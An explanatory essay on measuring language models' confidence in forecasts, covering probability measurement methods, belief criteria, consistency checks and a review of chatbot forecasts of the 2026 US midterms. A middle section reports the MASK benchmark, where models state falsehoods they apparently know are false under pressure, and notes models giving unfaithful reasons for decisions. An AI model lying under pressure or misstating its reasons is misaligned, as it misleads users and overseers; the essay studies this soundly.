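Keeling and Street conclude that researchers usually mean phrases like "the model is 65% confident" literally. Such a phrase could be shorthand for the probability the model computes for the next word, but researchers use these phrases about all sorts of claims, not just the next word. It could also be shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model, whether or not the model has any opinion. Keeling and Street reject this reading because many of the researchers want to build honest models and worry that a model could give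 well-calibrated percentages merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if having confidence differs from imitating it.

A newspaper can often report a chatbot's forecast without claiming that the chatbot believes it. "ChatGPT gives Candidate A a 65% chance" is true if ChatGPT wrote that number, while "ChatGPT believes A will probably win" is a stronger claim.

Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's own reports, because developers train models to reproduce human language, and people often say how sure they are. A better argument starts from what models can do. Some can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because they represent how likely different layouts are. But they may instead rely on patterns in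 language that make the next word predictable. A forecast raises the same doubt, since a model may write that the mayor will probably win because it has estimated her chances, or because articles about sitting mayors often contain that sentence.

### Three percentages for one forecast

Even if models have credences, current methods may not measure them. Reports often confuse three measurements, which can give very different results for the same forecast. In this invented example, a model has to forecast whether Candidate A will beat Candidate B.

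| Measurement | How a researcher gets it | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Ask for A's chance of winning and read the reply | 65% |
| Token probability | Ask for one name and read the probability the model computes for "A" | 93% |
| Sampled frequency | Ask for one name in 100 new chats and count | 96% |

Keeling and Street point out that chance affects even the stated probability, which looks like the most direct measure. A model that writes 65% now might write 60% next time. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a forecasting system that weights every percentage the model might write by its token probability, then averages them. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of writing "60", a 30% chance of writing "65" and a 20% chance of writing "80". The weighted forecast is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 65 + 0.2 × 80, or 65.5%, with a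 standard deviation of about 7.6 points. The 50% is the chance that the model writes "60", not A's chance of winning. Averaging makes the forecast steadier, but it can't correct a model that habitually writes cautious numbers.

Token probabilities are also hard to treat as credences because they apply to words rather than claims. A model asked whether A will win might begin with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Probably". Keeling and Street consider adding up the probabilities of the words that mean yes and dividing by the total for yes and no. If the yes words have 52% and the no words 20%, this gives A a 72% chance. But this method ignores the 28% on "Probably", which also expresses a view of A's chances, and there is no obvious way to combine that view with the 72%. The probabilities also change when the researcher rewords the question.

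*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats a percentage printed in a reply as separate information from the token probabilities, and tracks the probability that falls outside the listed answers. A refusal to predict would fall there. If a model puts 80% on a disclaimer, 13% on A and 7% on B, then A's share of the remaining 20% is 65%. This recovers a hidden forecast only if the disclaimer lowers the probability of both names by the same proportion, and ChatGPT's Oscar answers gave reason to doubt that it does.

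The sampled frequency depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature *T*, the chance of each word is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. If the original probabilities are 65% for A and 35% for B, the model names A in 65% of runs at a temperature of 1, in 78% at 0.5 and in 58% at 2. Near zero it names A every time. Some software also removes unlikely words before choosing, which can also make the model name A every time. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and keeping every word. Even then, they say, we lack an explanation of why the frequencies should reflect the model's confidence.

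When the answer is a single word and the temperature is 1, each run is a draw from the token probabilities, so sampled frequency should agree with token probability. The correlation of 0.982 between them in EF-32B's forced forecasts is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that either would match a percentage the model wrote.

Studies disagree about which measurement is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues favoured token probabilities on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers did better than stated confidence. The paper adds that the measurement that appears best can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. To settle this for forecasts, researchers would need to take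 all three measurements on the same few hundred questions and score each against the outcomes.

### A 65% favourite and a count of runs

Suppose a model's information supports a 65% chance for Candidate A and 35% for Candidate B, and a reporter demands one name. With that same information, the model would name A in 65% of runs if it matched its answers to the probabilities, and in 100% of runs if it always named the likelier candidate.

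Naming A every time isn't a sign of overconfidence. A model that does so has a 65% chance of being right, while one that names A only 65% of the time has a 54.5% chance (0.65² + 0.35²). Training that rewards correct names should therefore push a model towards always naming the favourite.

The count can also mislead in the other direction. The table shows how often a model would name A under several combinations of estimate and rule.

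| Model's estimate of A's chance | How it chooses a name | Runs naming A |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Matches the probability | 65% |
| 65% | Always names the likelier candidate | 100% |
| 51% | Always names the likelier candidate | 100% |
| 58% | Squares the odds, then matches | 66% |
| 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs | Names whoever is likelier in that run | 66% |

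In the last row, the model's estimate lands above 50% in about two-thirds of the runs, and the model never chooses between the names at random. A reporter who gets A in 66 of 100 chats can't tell this near-tie from a 66% forecast without knowing which rule the model follows.

A model's answers can depart far from the proportions it is told to produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. It gave the first answer in all 200 separate requests. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to the other answer, so the instruction did affect its choice. When asked to describe the distribution instead of choosing an answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

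A higher temperature would not have fixed this. In some of these tests, GPT-4o's leading answer was more than a million times as likely as the next one. Bringing those odds to 70 to 30 would have required a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2. Jang and colleagues also found that post-training made the problem worse, although the base models weren't reliable either.

Other models follow neither rule exactly. In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were supposed to give one answer 60% of the time, but GPT-3.5 gave it 85% of the time and GPT-4 gave it 75% of the time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that Nemotron chose a named action in 56% of its immediate answers when told to choose it once in a hundred times, and in 81% when told to choose it half the time. Letting models reason made their choices more deterministic, and frontier models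 behaved the same way. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models passed none of the statistical tests when they produced each random number in a separate request.

Because all these models were told to randomise, the results don't show how a chatbot chooses a name when asked for the likely winner. They do show that a model can state the right percentages and still give answers in very different proportions. A comparison with real survey data also favours asking for the percentages. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions in the roles of 100 different Americans and counted the replies. They also asked it directly how Americans' answers would be distributed. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the survey) to 1 (no overlap), the direct estimates averaged 0.22 and the counts 0.46.

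A researcher could test how a model chooses a single answer by describing an urn with 65 red balls and 35 blue ones and asking it, in many new chats, to name the colour of the next ball drawn. If it always says red, then naming Candidate A in every chat is no evidence that it is nearly certain A will win. But the model might choose differently for elections, so it is simpler to ask for a percentage along with the name.

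### Conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the internal state is usually right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** it follows the rules of logic and probability, and survives rewording.
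- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

If an internal state is a model's belief about whether Bose will win the prize, its readings for "Bose will win" and "Bose will not win" should be compatible. The method used to read the state should also work for a mayoral election, and changing the state should change what the model writes about the prize.

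Accuracy is hard to check on forecasts because nobody knows the answers yet, so Herrmann and Levinstein leave future events out of their accuracy test. A researcher would have to find the internal state using settled facts and hope it works the same way for forecasts, or wait until the outcomes of enough forecasts are known.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they think its behaviour gives too little evidence about what it believes. An economist can find out which of two candidates a person thinks is more likely to win by offering a choice between a dollar if A wins and a dollar if B wins. A model can't collect the dollar, and may have no reason to choose the bet that is more likely to pay.

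The strongest reply is that belief is a pattern in behaviour, so a researcher doesn't need to find it inside the network. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman for a version of this view, in which a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. People attributed beliefs to one another in this way long before anyone could scan a brain.

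Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into a test, using 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. They made 16 requests to each model about every case, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as which condition to study further.

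The researchers put the same decision to a model in several ways. They might tell it to act if the probability was above one-third, ask it to decide whether to act given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet at two to one. The model should say yes to all three when it believes the chance is above one-third, so a model that believes the chance is 40% should say yes each time.

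They then assumed that all 16 answers about a case depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They estimated this number from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get half right. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the hidden number, especially in the most capable models.

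This is good evidence that a percentage from a strong model can reflect something that also guides its other answers. It isn't evidence of accuracy, because a consistently wrong model would do equally well. It also doesn't show that the estimate existed before anyone asked, because the researchers gave the model a full description of the case each time, and the model could have worked out the number from that.

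Smolin and Wilder also found that models' estimates changed as they reasoned. It may then make more sense to attribute a belief to one conversation than to "ChatGPT". Some weaker models seemed to use one underlying estimate but convert it into different numbers for different requests. Such a model might always rank Bose above Adler, but its "60%" in a bet could reflect a different underlying estimate from its "60%" in a forecast.

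These findings don't settle whether models have credences in Keeling and Street's sense, which requires a real mental state that causes behaviour. But a credence in the weaker sense is still useful to a reader who has a forecast, because it helps them anticipate the model's other answers.

### Forecasts that should fit together

Readers can test whether a model's forecasts are coherent before the event happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten checks, built from groups of related questions that were put to the models separately. Suppose a model gives both the Democrat and the Republican a 60% chance of winning the presidency. By its forecasts, two tickets that each pay $1 if their candidate wins are worth 60 cents apiece. Someone could sell the model both tickets for $1.20, pay out $1 whichever of the two wins, and keep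 20 cents.

They measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a particular kind of market. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the measure is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the point at which Paleka and colleagues start counting a failure. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by ten points, it is about 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%.

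The table shows four of the checks for OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. In each pair, the left figure is for questions from forecasting websites and the right figure is for questions written from news articles. The last column gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, leaving out forecasters that did worse than random guessing. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

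| What should hold | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "A wins" and "A does not win" add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same forecast | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| If one event implies another, it is no likelier than the other | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Chance of A winning × chance of a tax cut if A wins = chance of both | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

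The most familiar check, which compares forecasts for an event and its opposite, was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions. The check on conditional forecasts was a much better guide on both sets of questions. Stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, which may explain part of the link. The researchers tested only a limited range of models, all from 2024, so the failure rates may not hold for current ones.

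Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini forecast several related events, then adjusted the forecasts until a trader could no longer profit from contradictions among them. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate, as measured by Brier score.

Coherence is evidence for a belief because a single estimate behind all the answers would make them fit together, but answers can also fit together without one. A chatbot that always answers 50% passes the first two checks in the table, though it fails the last one because 50% of 50% is 25%. A chatbot that copies betting prices will be about as coherent as the bettors, even if it has no estimate of its own. And if a reader asks about an event and its opposite in the same chat, the model only has to subtract its first answer from 100.

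Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about facts. A model could track what most people in the West believe, and its answers might be coherent without expressing what it takes to be true. If its forecasts pass several different checks in separate chats, they more likely come from the same estimate, especially if some of the checks involve conditional forecasts. Failing a check by a few points is only weak evidence against this, since a model can give slightly different forecasts when asked the same question twice.

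### A neutral answer and an answer under pressure

A model may have a stable estimate and state something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for this in questions of fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask a model each question three times, phrased neutrally, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat answers that agree as the model's belief. In a separate conversation, they give the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. They count the response as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, but not if it only evades the question.

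Among the ten models with listed figures, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

Ren and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, and its grades matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched their classification 83.6% of the time, so in most of these cases the model could still identify its statement as false.

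A model can therefore give a different definite answer under pressure than it gives when asked neutrally. But the pressure in MASK pushes the model toward a particular falsehood, so it is more like pressing for an answer in a particular direction than like saying "Give one percentage". Through sycophancy, a hint alone can produce a similar difference. Ren and colleagues also avoided disputed claims and prompts that supplied new evidence, because a model might reasonably change its answer in those cases.

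Their method would need changes to work on forecasts. A chatbot that refuses the neutral question gives no baseline, so the researcher would first have to press it in neutral terms until it gave a percentage. The researcher could then ask it to speak as Candidate A's press officer. If it first gave A a 35% chance and then tells voters that A is likely to win, the two answers conflict. A change from 41% to 45% could be ordinary variation between runs. And if the press officer's instructions included a new poll, even a large change might be a sensible update.

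### Reading activations

Researchers sometimes look beyond a model's written answers by reading its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They train a separate program, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a sentence is true. In principle, a probe could classify "Bose will win the Harbour Prize" as true or false even if the chatbot refused to give a forecast.

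Levinstein and Herrmann show how such a probe can fail. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but their test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that went along with truth in the original sentences.

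A probe for forecasts could go wrong in a similar way. If it learned to recognise familiar statements, it might give the highest score to whichever candidate newspapers most often describe as likely to win. Keeling and Street also raise the possibility that activations predict truth because they encode something like a desire that happens to correlate with it. If popular candidates won most of the elections in a set, it would be hard to tell whether a probe was detecting forecasts or just popularity.

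Changing a model's activations is a stronger test than reading them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe work in which Marks and Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to mark a sentence as true, then checked whether the model's true-or-false answer changed. If it does, the model was probably using those activations. But Marks and Tegmark also found that the pattern marking truth seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities, which counts against a uniform representation of truth. A probe trained on facts about cities may therefore fail on statements about elections.

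In 2025, Ren and colleagues changed the activations of two older Llama 2 models to resemble those the models produced when told to be honest. The smaller model's honesty score on MASK rose by 6.6% and the larger one's by 13.1%. Simply adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores by 12.2% and 8.8%, so neither method was clearly better. The experiment shows that activations affect whether a model states its belief, but the researchers didn't try to read a forecast from them. Chatbot apps don't let users see or change activations.

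### The reasons a chatbot gives

A chatbot that gives Candidate A a 65% chance will usually offer reasons, such as a lead in the polls or a strong economy. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Zhou and Joachims, who showed in 2023 how easily someone can justify a model's decisions with reasons that don't reflect how it works. They imagine a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It might use race or gender in its decision but give other reasons.

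Written reasoning sometimes affects a forecast and sometimes seems to justify an answer the model was already likely to give. Smolin and Wilder found that estimates change during reasoning, which suggests that the written steps can affect the forecast. In the 2026 test of EF-32B, however, reasoning seldom corrected a wrong first answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that the final reply can also leave out doubts that appeared in the reasoning.

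Citations don't show what produced an answer either. In Parikh's test, GPT-6.1 Sol still mostly recommended Democrats when web search was off. So even if it cited a news article with search on, it might have made the same recommendation without the article.

A reader can test a chatbot's stated reason for a forecast by changing the evidence it cites. Suppose the reader pastes in a poll, and the chatbot gives A a 65% chance, citing A's lead. The reader can ask again in new chats with web search off, first without the poll and then with an invented poll that puts B ahead. If the forecast stays near 65% both times, the poll had little influence, whatever reason the chatbot gave. If it falls to 40% when B leads, the poll influenced the forecast, though the chatbot may not have weighed it as it described.

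An unfaithful explanation can still be useful because the reader can check its claims. If the chatbot's explanation is that A leads by six points but A is behind in the latest poll, the reader has good reason to distrust the 65% forecast, even without knowing whether the model used the poll.

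## How pressed forecasts of the 2026 US midterms turned out

Several writers pressed chatbots to forecast the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and published the answers before the vote. The models could not have learned the results in training or found them online, so these forecasts avoid the leakage that spoils many tests on past events.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relies on race calls by the Associated Press. They went from 214 House seats to at least 259 out of 435 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Three House seats were still undecided on 2 December, pending a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

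Democrats and the independents who side with them went from 47 to 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Two of those seats took days to settle. On 4 November, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) showed a near tie in Mississippi and the Republican ahead in Alaska. The Democrat won Mississippi after several days of counting, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). The Associated Press called Alaska for Mary Peltola, also a Democrat, on 17 November. Anyone scoring forecasts on election night would have had to leave out both states or risk getting them wrong.

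### Election-night scenes from Claude and ChatGPT

Rational Ground (2026) ran the most elaborate of these tests. Its ordinary forecast comes from a statistical model, not a chatbot. The model uses polls, past votes and campaign money, adds a small bonus for sitting members, and simulates the election 20,000 times a day. On 8 October it gave Democrats a 65% chance of winning the Senate, meaning they won it in about 13,000 of the simulations, and a 91% chance of winning the House.

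The site borrowed the idea for its election-night scenes from Pham and Cunningham's stories about the Oscars. Claude and ChatGPT write thousands of scenes a day, covering 123 races, and the site counts how often each candidate wins.

Each chatbot writes two versions of a scene, one "blind" and one "briefed". For the blind version, it gets only the race, the two candidates and the date. For the briefed version, it also gets the site's polling average, the latest polls and the campaign money. The site withholds its own odds so that the chatbots can't copy them. But polls are one of the main inputs to those odds, so a briefed chatbot can still produce a similar forecast.

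The briefing made a large difference in the first two days. In blind scenes, both chatbots mostly picked the Republican in the Texas, Ohio and Kansas Senate races, as those states had voted for years. Democrats won all three. With the briefing, the forecasts moved strongly towards whoever led the polls, and every Texas forecast picked the Democrat, James Talarico. In races where the site's model put the odds between 30% and 70%, briefed forecasts matched the model's favourite 75% of the time and blind ones 63% to 65%. These percentages measure agreement with another forecast, not accuracy.

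Claude declined about 45% of the blind scenes and 17% of the briefed ones, while ChatGPT declined none. Rational Ground counted these refusals and didn't retry them. Its count seems to include both outright refusals and replies that opened with a disclaimer. In one reply about Maine, Claude wrote that it didn't want to pass off an invented result as a real projection.

The drop from 45% to 17% suggests that missing information caused part of Claude's reluctance, since only the briefing changed. But the briefing may also have reduced the reluctance by making the fictional scene more believable, because a news anchor who has just read the polls has grounds for making a call.

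The refusals make Claude's blind percentages hard to interpret. Suppose it wrote 20 scenes about one race, declined nine, and had the Democrat win three of the other eleven. Those eleven scenes give the Democrat 27%. With the nine missing scenes included, the figure could be anywhere from 15%, if the Democrat won none of them, to 60%, if the Democrat won them all. Retrying until Claude complied would have filled the gap, but the scenes it agreed to write might not match the ones it declined.

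Rational Ground promised to score its model, the blind scenes and the briefed scenes on 3 November. A news search found no such scores, though the site keeps its full forecast behind a paywall and may have published them there. Its early figures allow a small check on the Senate as a whole. The site lets members mix the chatbots' calls into its model at a weight of 20%, and the table shows how each version would score now that Democrats have won, with lower scores being better.

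| Version of the forecast, early October | Democrats' chance of winning the Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Site's model with blind scenes mixed in | 59% | 0.168 |
| Site's model alone | 66% | 0.116 |
| Site's model with briefed scenes mixed in | 71% | 0.084 |

The blind scenes made the forecast worse and the briefed ones made it better. But this is only one event, and anything that raised the chance the forecast gave the Democrats would have improved the score.

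### Twenty-four scenes out of 24

The two chatbots together wrote 24 clear briefed scenes about the Texas Senate race, and Talarico won in every one. The site's own model gave him a 65% chance of winning and his opponent, Ken Paxton, about a one in three chance. The 24 scenes put an upper limit on how often the chatbots write a different ending, but they don't show that Talarico was nearly certain to win.

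If the chance that Paxton wins in any one scene is *r*, the chance that he wins in none of 24 scenes is (1 − *r*)²⁴, which falls to 5% when *r* is 11.7%. So a run of 24 scenes without a Paxton win would be surprising if he won more than about 12% of such scenes. Statisticians also use a shortcut called the rule of three. When something has not happened in *n* tries, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 12.5% for 24 scenes.

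Even that limit assumes the scenes are independent draws from the same process. They came from two chatbots, and if each wrote 12, the limit for either one alone is about 22%. They also came from the first two days of the experiment, when the polls in the briefing can hardly have changed. A new poll with Paxton ahead might have changed the outcome of most of the scenes at once.

However many scenes the chatbots write, the results can't put a limit on Paxton's chance of winning the election. A chatbot that rated Talarico barely ahead, and always wrote the leader as the winner, would also produce 24 out of 24. The count does show that the chatbots weren't picking winners at the 65% rate the site's model implied, because at that rate 24 in a row would happen about once in 31,000 attempts. Rational Ground's explanation is that these models tend to write clean stories, so it gives them a weight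 of only 20%.

Talarico won Texas by 55.1% to 43%, according to the early count in *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?* (Jaime, 2026). If we read the scenes as a 100% forecast of his win, their Brier score for Texas is 0, against 0.12 for the site's model. But we can't judge from one race whether that certainty was justified.

### Ten chatbots, with and without sources

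Two weeks before the election, Wheeler (2026) questioned ten chatbots for *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, in his newsletter American Muckrakers. He asked who would win the House, who would win the Senate, and how many governors each party would have. He wanted one answer to each question and ruled out replies such as "it depends on turnout". The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Mistral, Perplexity, Qwen and Meta's chatbot.

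In the first round, Wheeler told the ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model before answering. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate, and their forecasts for the number of Democratic governors ranged only from 24 to 27. In the second round they had no such sources, and six of the ten said that Republicans would keep the Senate. Democrats won both chambers, so the unanimous first-round forecast was right and at least six chatbots got the Senate wrong in the second round.

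Wheeler dismissed the agreement as "one opinion in ten costumes" because the chatbots had all read the same few websites. Agreement is much stronger evidence when forecasters make their mistakes independently. If ten independent forecasters are each right 70% of the time and all name the same party, the odds in its favour are (7/3)¹⁰, or roughly 4,800 to 1, assuming both parties looked equally likely beforehand. If all ten copy a single source that is right 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as with one forecast.

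The six wrong answers weren't foolish. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats, and several of the states they had to win had backed Donald Trump in 2024. From late May to election day, their chance of winning the Senate averaged only 52% on the betting site Polymarket and 51% on its rival Kalshi, according to Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. A chatbot with no news from the campaign had even less reason to expect a Democratic win. A 55% chance for Republicans would have been a reasonable forecast, but Wheeler demanded a flat answer, so any such estimate became a wrong one.

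In both Wheeler's test and Rational Ground's, the chatbots leaned towards Republicans when they relied only on their training, and towards Democrats once they had the polls. Neither test is a careful experiment. Wheeler doesn't report asking each chatbot more than once, so some of the six might have answered differently on another try.

### Grok's calls, race by race

The journalist Sharyl Attkisson (2026) published a longer forecast from Grok, written 11 days before the election. She asked it to predict the House and Senate races, taking into account the polls, turnout, and how accurate polls had been with and without Trump on the ballot. She did not name a favourite. Grok called its answer "pure speculation" and then predicted a winner and a vote share in each close race. The table shows how its eight Senate calls and five of its House calls turned out.

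| Race | Grok's call | Winner | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate | Talarico (D), 51–49 | Talarico | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Hinson (R), 51–49 | Turek (D) | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Ricketts (R), 52–48 | Ricketts | Yes |
| Ohio Senate | Brown (D), 51–49 | Brown | Yes |
| Alaska Senate | Peltola (D), 51–49 | Peltola | Yes |
| Maine Senate | Jackson (D), 50.5–49.5 | Jackson | Yes |
| Michigan Senate | El-Sayed (D), 52–48 | El-Sayed | Yes |
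| Kansas Senate | Marshall (R), 53–47 | Hamilton (D) | No |
| Arizona 6th | Mendoza (D), 51–49 | Mendoza | Yes |
| Colorado 8th | The Democrat, 52–48 | Rutinel (D) | Yes |
| Pennsylvania 8th | The Democrat, 51–49 | The Democrat | Yes |
| Texas 15th | De La Cruz (R), 51–49 | Pulido (D) | No |
| Wisconsin 3rd | The Democrat, 51–49 | Cooke (D) | Yes |

Most of the winners listed in the table are from The Indian Express. Alaska's is from CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026), and Kimmins, in *MAGA Pundits Humiliated as Bold Poll Predictions Implode*, confirms that Nebraska stayed Republican. The result for Pennsylvania's 8th district is based on NPR's report that Democrats unseated Republicans in all of the state's competitive House races. Grok also predicted Democratic wins in five districts that the table leaves out: Iowa's 2nd, Michigan's 7th and 10th, New York's 17th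 and Virginia's 2nd.

Ten of the 13 calls on these close races were right, but picking the Republican's opponent every time would have got 12, missing only Nebraska. If we treat Grok's eight Senate calls as certainties, its two misses give a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50% for every race. That is harsh, because Grok described most of these races as toss-ups. But it gave vote shares rather than chances of winning, so nobody can score the doubt it expressed.

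Grok also said South Carolina and Mississippi looked solidly or likely Republican, but Democrats won both. Its seat totals were further off than its picks. It projected that Democrats would win 51 or 52 Senate seats, and they won 56. It projected 230 to 235 House seats for them, at least 24 fewer than they won.

Grok's Senate total also doesn't quite match its predictions for individual seats, which a reader could have noticed before the election. Grok started Democrats at 47 seats, including independents. Its table then gave them four Republican seats (Texas, Ohio, Alaska and Maine), and it listed North Carolina, another Republican seat, as solidly or likely Democratic. Those five gains would bring Democrats to 52, but Grok put the gain at "about 4" and reached 52 only by counting the independents twice.

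Almost all of Grok's errors underestimated the Democrats. Jaime gives vote shares for five of the Senate races in the table, and *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) gives first-choice votes for Alaska. In all six races, the Democrat's margin was better than Grok had predicted, by 5.8 points on average, ranging from 2.3 in Alaska to 10.8 in Kansas. These counts are incomplete, but a few late ballots would not reverse the pattern.

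### Forecasts at second hand

Grok said that it had relied on public polls, race ratings and historical patterns. Wheeler's ten chatbots had read betting prices, and in one of Claude's briefed scenes about Texas, the network explains that "the margin tracks the polls almost exactly". In each case a chatbot passed on what pollsters, analysts or bettors had already worked out. A headline that AI expects Democrats to win the Senate may therefore be Polymarket's forecast without the percentage.

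Leaving out the percentage matters more than leaving out the credit, because Polymarket's 76% chance for Democrats in the Senate at the end of the campaign still gave Republicans about a one-in-four chance of holding the chamber. Wheeler also told the chatbots to read his own model. If they did, their answers partly repeated his forecast, and he couldn't count that part as support for it. Rational Ground avoided this problem by withholding its odds.

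A chatbot can also repeat a mistake in what it reads. Jaime writes that a polling average gave Talarico a 48.5% "chance" and Paxton 46.3%, but those numbers are shares of support in the polls. A chatbot that summarised the article faithfully could tell a user that Talarico had slightly less than an even chance. A candidate with a two-point lead usually has a better than even chance of winning, and Polymarket's price for Talarico was 67%.

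Some errors come from the chatbots themselves. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a continuing study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that puts voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search features. The questions cover projected winners, candidates' records and voting rules. In October, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. These rates don't show how often the projected winners were wrong, but they are a reason to look up the polls a chatbot cites.

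### Polling models and betting markets

Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, a site with its own election model, and compared the model's final odds with those of other forecasters and the betting markets. The table adds the first-round answers from Wheeler's ten chatbots, with each flat answer treated as a 100% forecast. The Brier scores for the professional models and markets come from Morris, except The Economist's Senate score, which is calculated here from its 52% forecast.

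| Forecaster | House, chance | House, score | Senate, chance | Senate, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chatbots with sources | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| The Economist | about 93% | 0.005 | 52% | 0.23 |

On these two questions the chatbots beat every professional forecaster and both markets. They named the favourite and expressed no doubt, which gives a perfect score whenever the favourite wins. If Republicans had held the Senate, each chatbot would have scored 1, the worst possible, and Silver Bulletin would have scored 0.67. The six that named Republicans in the second round did score 1. Wheeler also published two weeks before the vote, while the other forecasts are final ones.

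Single races make a fairer comparison because there are more of them. Jaime lists Polymarket's odds for six of the eight Senate races that Grok called. The market's favourite won five of the six, all but Iowa, and the market's odds had an average Brier score of 0.15. Grok called four of the six correctly, which gives a score of 0.33 if each call is treated as certain. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since Grok answered 11 days before the election, and part comes from scoring Grok's calls as certainties but the market's as percentages.

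In his own assessment, Morris ranks his model, FiftyPlusOne, second overall behind Silver Bulletin. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026), he reports that the newspaper ranked it first over the whole campaign, though betting markets did better on individual races in the last days. As he describes them, neither comparison included a chatbot.

The Economist did worst on the Senate. Its data editor, Rosenheck, explains in *A post mortem of our election model* that the model was built on the assumption that undecided voters would tend to vote against the president's party. In the last weeks the share of undecided voters in the polls fell from 9.4% to 6.9%, the lowest level in a midterm since 1966. This lowered the model's estimate of the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate from 62% to 52%. When Rosenheck replaced the undecided-voter factor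 with a simple midterm effect, the estimate rose to 68%. He had noticed the problem two days before the election but decided it was too late to redesign the model.

Grok wrote that Kansas's Republican fundamentals outweighed surprisingly competitive polling. Users can dispute that reason, but they can't change a setting and rerun the forecast. The closest they can come is to ask again with different evidence.

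### One election and many races

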